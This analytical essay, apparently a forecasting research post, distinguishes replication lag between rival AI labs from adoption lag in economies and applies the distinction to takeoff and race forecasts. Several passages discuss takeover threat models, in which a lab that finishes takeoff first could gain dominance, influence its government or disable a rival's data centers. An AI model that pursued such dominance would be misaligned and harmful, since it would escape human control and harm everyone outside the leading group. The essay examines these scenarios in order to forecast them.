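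| Source | Takeoff | Rival's lag | Basis for the lag | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Days to decades, as separate cases | 1 to 60 months | Six past races | Not part of the comparison |
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | Progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution | 12 months, narrowing to 6 | Judgment and analogy | Only as a source of leaks |
| *AI 2027* | About a year, or five times slower or faster | 3 to 9 months, about 6 for China | Judgment | Separate |
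| AI Futures Project, 2025 model | Calculated for the leader | User must add it | None | Separate from the milestones |
| Davidson | 3 years, plus up to one more | User must add it | None | Separate from the milestones |

None of these works uses a country's adoption lag as the rival's lag, but the values they use for L are mostly judgments. A forecaster can now replace them with measurements.

### Whether a lead gives power

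A lab that finishes takeoff first may still be unable to take over the world. The wiki page *Soft-hard takeoff* suggests that Christiano doubts it could, because runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's and could fight back. The size of the capability gap depends on L, T and the acceleration. A rival seven months behind at the current pace has a time horizon about a quarter as long as the leader's, which may be enough for a good defense. After a fivefold acceleration confined to the leading lab, the rival's horizon would be hundreds of times shorter than the leader's.

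The other developers could also form a coalition and share their research. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, and adds that a successful coalition would be another project that might win. His first argument seems weak now that Chinese labs publish their weights, because members of a coalition could share models even if their researchers never met. But they could not run a model that the leader had kept to itself, so the coalition would still trail the leader by as much as its best member does.

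Christiano accepts that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he has doubts about companies, which have no armies. Kokotajlo answers that a company could use its AI to help it gain control of its government through lobbying and other influence. That is possible, but this extra step takes time, and other people can see and resist it. A seven-month lead therefore gives a company less of an advantage than it would give a state.

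Power also depends on putting a capability to use, which is where adoption properly enters a race model. If the leader's armed forces need I_A months to field a new capability and the follower's need I_B, the leader's advantage in the field is

L + I_B − I_A

With a seven-month lag, a leader that needs 24 months and a follower that needs 18, the advantage is one month. If the follower needs only 12, it fields the capability five months before the leader. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb illustrates a similar limit. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and it did not conquer the world. (Kokotajlo's claim is only about having the ability, which a leader might choose not to use.)

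Some capabilities need much less integration than others. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* (Mowshowitz, 2025) lists drone swarms and decisive cyber weapons among the ways AI could bring military dominance. Cyberattacks need less integration because they mainly require computers the developer already has, while drones have to be built in factories. In *AI 2027*, officials value Agent-2 chiefly because thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at once. For hacking, I_A and I_B may both be close to zero, so nearly all of the capability lag becomes a lead in use.

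Progress could also hit a ceiling. *AI 2027* notes that research sped up a hundredfold would take only weeks to reach the diminishing returns and physical limits that ordinary research would have reached after five to ten years. In the fivefold example, suppose the ceiling is 60 months of progress at the old pace beyond the threshold. The leader reaches it in month 12 and the follower in month 19. The gap then closes completely, unless the leader uses those seven months to stop the follower, for example by disabling its data centers.

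## Checking a forecast for confusion between the two delays

Published race models separate the two delays, but the delays are easier to confuse in an opinion piece or briefing, where a writer may give one number for "the gap" without defining it. A reader can check such a text in four steps.

1. Underline every "lag", "lead", "gap", "behind", "caught up" and "diffusion".
2. Beside each one, write the unit of analysis and the events that start and stop the clock.
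3. Trace each number to the study that produced it, and note what the study measured.
4. Replace the number with the other delay and see whether the conclusion changes.

The word "diffusion" needs particular care because it can refer to either delay. Ben Cottier's study of the diffusion of large language models is about how long rivals took to match GPT-3, which is a replication lag. When Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University, writes about diffusion, he means adoption throughout an economy.

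Replacing one delay with the other shows how much the forecast depends on that choice, but it does not prove a mistake, because a sound forecast would also change if it used the wrong delay. The mistake is using a study that measured one delay in a forecast that needs the other. If the conclusion is the same with either delay, this mistake does little harm.

The table below applies the second step to phrases from four texts. Two are the press release for WIPO's 2026 report and an article on Stanford's AI Index in Business Today, an Indian magazine. The other two are essays from the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

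| Phrase | Unit | Clock starts | Clock stops | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adoption lags" (WIPO) | Country | Invention | Estimated first use | Adoption lag |
| "Time gap" in patent citations (WIPO) | Patents | Inventors at home cite a patent | Inventors abroad cite it | Spread of know-how |
| "Capability gaps" (WIPO) | Country | None | None | Apparently, differences in skills and institutions |
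| "Performance gap" (Business Today) | Each country's best model | None | None | Difference in test scores |
| "Lags decades behind" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) | Organizations in high-stakes fields | Researchers develop a method | Organizations use it | Delay in use |
| "Within months" (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) | States and other adversaries | The frontier reaches a level | An adversary matches it | Replication lag |

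Only two of the six phrases describe a delay that this kind of forecast usually needs. "Capability gap" is especially easy to misread because AI researchers also use it for a difference between models.

Business Today opens by saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI has effectively closed. The sentence it then quotes from the AI Index covers only model performance. Someone who remembered only the opening might think the two countries were level in every respect, but the same article puts American private investment at more than 20 times China's disclosed figure. The opening is loose, but it doesn't confuse the two delays, because the article draws no conclusion about how much either country uses AI.

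### A constructed forecast about a lab's lead

Nobody published the following forecast. It is constructed to show the error in its plainest form.

> New technologies take 41 years to reach the average country. So the first lab to build an AI that matches human researchers, in January 2028, will keep its lead for decades, and there will be no real race.

The forecast uses WIPO's average adoption lag, 41 years, as the length of the lab's lead, which is a replication lag. WIPO did not measure how long rival manufacturers took to copy any of the technologies. With a lag of six months instead of 41 years, the lead ends in mid-2028, so the forecast's conclusion depends entirely on using the wrong lag.

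To repair the forecast, its author has to decide which rival matters. By Epoch AI's scores, no American lab held the lead for more than three and a half months between April and November 2025. For the best Chinese model, the earlier forecast for December 2027 gave an 80 percent range of 4 to 12 months, plus one or two months for the time a leader uses its model before release. A corrected version could read:

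> The first lab to build such an AI, in January 2028, will probably have an American rival at the same level by that summer and a Chinese one between June 2028 and March 2029.

The range is for the backward-looking gap, but this forecast needs the forward-looking one. The Chinese dates should therefore be later if Chinese labs are improving more slowly than American ones at that point.

### A constructed forecast about a country catching up

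The opposite error is to use a gap between models to predict what will happen to an economy. This example is also invented, and written as if in December 2026.

> Chinese models are only six months behind American ones, and anyone can download them. China has therefore caught up in AI, and by June 2027 its economy will gain as much from AI as the American economy gains today.

The six-month figure comes from tests of models, such as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, which involved no firms or workers. "Caught up" has no unit. The claim about economic gains requires a usage lag.

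Microsoft reports that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States. It puts the American share at 33.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026, a rise of about six points a year. If the Chinese share rises at the same pace, it will reach 33 percent in early 2028. This rough estimate could easily be wrong by a year, because it assumes the American pace and starts from an old Chinese figure.

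It also counts only users. Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, none of them in China, had seen no effect on productivity. If the American economy gains very little today, China could match that gain by June 2027 and the constructed forecast would come true for a reason its author never considered. A better version would separate the claims:

> The best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. Around 2028, the share of people in China who use AI could reach what the American share was in mid-2026. The effect on output depends on how heavily firms use AI and may take years longer.

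The same correction applies to the claim that every economy will change within months because open-weight models are close to the frontier. When a country's firms download a model that matches the frontier, the replication lag is over, but the firms have only begun to reorganize their work.

### Narayanan and Kapoor

A reader can fairly say that an author has confused the two delays only after finding a passage that uses a measurement of one to support a conclusion about the other without arguing for a connection. An ambiguous word or a wrong prediction isn't enough.

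By this standard, Narayanan and Kapoor do not confuse the two delays, although their prediction that AI will take decades to transform the economy can look like the first constructed forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between invention, which produces new AI methods, innovation, which turns those methods into products, and adoption, which is the decision to use the products. They expect these to happen at different speeds. "Normal" means comparable to electricity or the internet, so they are not predicting small effects.

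In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support their claim that adoption is slow with evidence about users. In earlier research, they listed about 50 applications of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this partly to safety, because it is hard to test a complicated model for every situation it may encounter. For example, Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis that had seemed accurate in its own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

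They also cite a survey which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Two years later, Harvard's tracker put the share of working hours at 5.3 percent, so use at work has grown past that range but is still a small part of the working week.

A short replication lag would not refute the forecast in "AI as Normal Technology". The paper predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, according to a guide to its argument in the newsletter of the same name. The guide distinguishes deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, less than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day.

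Kapoor and Narayanan use both delays in their 2026 essay and distinguish between them. They predict that AI will affect jobs slowly because companies must build products, change how they work and deal with regulation. They don't apply that argument to misuse, because an attacker can skip slow organizational adoption. They also argue that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months, so restricting access to models would delay misuse only briefly.

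The claim about adversaries is too broad if it means that most countries could build such models. Most have no leading model of their own, so they would have to download an open-weight model or buy access to a closed one, which the seller can cut off.

Slow adoption causes a bigger problem for their preferred policy, which is to make society more resilient to attacks. Suppose that a leading model learns to find a new kind of software flaw. If rivals publish an equal model after L months, attackers need A months to use it, and a hospital needs D months to install defenses, the hospital is exposed for

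D − (L + A) months

With a lag of six months, a delay of one month for the attackers and a delay of 24 months for the hospital, the exposure lasts 17 months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk, and they want governments to help these institutions prepare sooner. Their evidence suggests that D will be long without such help. But restrictions that add three months to L would still leave the hospital exposed for 14 months, so the example also supports their doubts about restrictions.

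The essay responds to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). It describes Thompson as sharing its view on jobs but being much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. These views are consistent because the two questions depend on different delays.

### Adoption inside the labs

The most detailed criticism comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospitals. The AI as Normal Technology guide counters with an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but the uses counted included transcribing dictated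 notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Much of this dispute is about what counts as use, and it has no bearing on how quickly one lab can match another.

The group's argument about AI research matters more for a race. The group argues that concerns about slow diffusion "lose most of their force" inside AI labs, which face little regulation, know how to use AI and can start using a new model immediately. Later evidence supports this. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports Anthropic's claim in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, which suggests that such use also speeds up progress. Salvaggio is more skeptical,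 and points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and was about to go public.

In September 2026, before METR published that estimate, Narayanan argued that automating tasks does not necessarily produce faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. At many software companies, AI now writes nearly all the code. These companies release software somewhat faster, but the benefit to users is unclear, and the companies still need programmers. Narayanan expects the same in AI research, because nobody can precisely specify the work between tasks, so people will still do it. METR's estimate is evidence of some acceleration, but the low end of its range is almost no acceleration, and twice the pace is still compatible with the human bottleneck Narayanan describes.

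The critics are right that forecasters should not apply a decades-long adoption estimate to a lab's use of its own model. But fast adoption inside the leading lab mainly affects the length of takeoff. It does not by itself lengthen the replication lag, because rival labs can adopt their own models just as quickly. A forecaster who infers from immediate adoption within labs that the leader will finish takeoff alone has left out the replication lag.

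*AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this wouldn't make AI continuous with past technologies. This is a reasonable warning against extrapolating from early adoption, but it doesn't show that Narayanan and Kapoor have confused adoption lags with replication lags.

They also concede in the AI as Normal Technology guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something of that kind causes a sharp break.

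### When slow adoption does slow a lab

In November 2025 the two camps agreed in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually through the economy until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that the world would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years. They disagreed about whether a lab could build it without long real-world use. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the need for real-world feedback to limit the pace.

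Because of that need, an estimate that adoption will take decades can be relevant to a race between labs. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Better software let the cars drive in more conditions, the driving produced more data, and the data improved the software. Each round could be only somewhat larger than the last because mistakes were dangerous, and the process took over two decades. By contrast, the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of science and social policy to resemble driving, because progress depends on experiments involving people.

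AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that the self-driving cars took so long because they learned too little from each mile, and that better AI could learn more. It adds that ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, which an AI that learns more efficiently could use.

When a computer can score the result, as in making a program run faster, AI research seems closer to chess than to driving. It is closer to driving when the goal is a model that customers can rely on for months of unsupervised work. So the link is weaker for an AI that speeds up research than for one that can do every job, and a forecaster should say which kind of AI the race is about.

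The forecaster also has to explain why the lab can't get the data from simulations, paid testers or its own staff, and how long it would take to get it from customers. The average country's adoption lag is the wrong measure of that time. A developer of driverless cars, for example, can learn from a few cities without waiting for most countries to have the cars.

Even if the link holds, a slow race does not by itself give the leader a longer lead. Suppose that the last step to strong AGI takes five years of wide use, and that a rival six months behind starts the same process with as many customers. The leader finishes after five years and the rival after five and a half, so the lead is still six months. The lead would grow only if the leader's customers gave it something the rival could not get, such as better data or the revenue to buy more chips.

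### Ding's case for wide use

For some questions about rivalry between countries, the adoption lag matters more than the replication lag. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding summarizes his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity, computers and AI have uses in nearly every sector, and that a country gains most from such a technology by spreading it through the whole economy. This raises productivity and, over decades, economic power. Ding contrasts this with the theory that a country becomes the leading economy by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries.

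Japan is one of Ding's main cases. In the late twentieth century, many Americans feared that Japan's lead in semiconductors and consumer electronics would make it the leading economy. Productivity in the Japanese industries that produced information technology grew as fast as in their American counterparts. But it grew far more slowly in the industries that used the technology intensively, and Japan's overall productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. The Soviet Union also pioneered new technologies but lacked the markets that would have spread them quickly. Ding concludes that education matters a great deal, because a country needs many engineers who can apply a technology as well as a few who can invent it.

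According to Ding's argument, the usage lag is the right delay for forecasting which country will have the stronger economy in 20 years. The date of a country's first use and the score of its best model can't replace it.

Ding called China a "fast follower" in AI in The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). He thinks people overestimate how well China spreads technology through its economy, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Microsoft's figures for 2025 are consistent with this, since a smaller share of people used AI in China than in the US. But those figures measure people's use of generative AI, while the AI Index reports that China installs the most industrial robots. A forecaster applying Ding's argument would need figures for many industries.

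Ding's argument also depends on the replication lag. He thinks the contest between countries depends on who uses a foundational technology best, but only because one country can rarely keep all the innovations to itself. A six-month lag fits that premise, because productivity takes decades to change a country's position. The premise would fail if one developer went through takeoff alone and kept the results. The three industrial revolutions Ding studied offer little guidance about that case, because none involved a technology that could do research on its own successor.

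Ding criticizes American export controls on chips because they aim to keep innovations from rivals, while his history suggests that the US would gain more from spreading AI at home. This is well supported as advice about economic growth, but weaker as an argument that the controls are useless. They might lengthen China's replication lag over the next few years, which matters for cyberattacks or a short takeoff. A government could accept Ding's account of the past and still want the controls if it expected takeoff to end before wide use of AI could change the balance of power.
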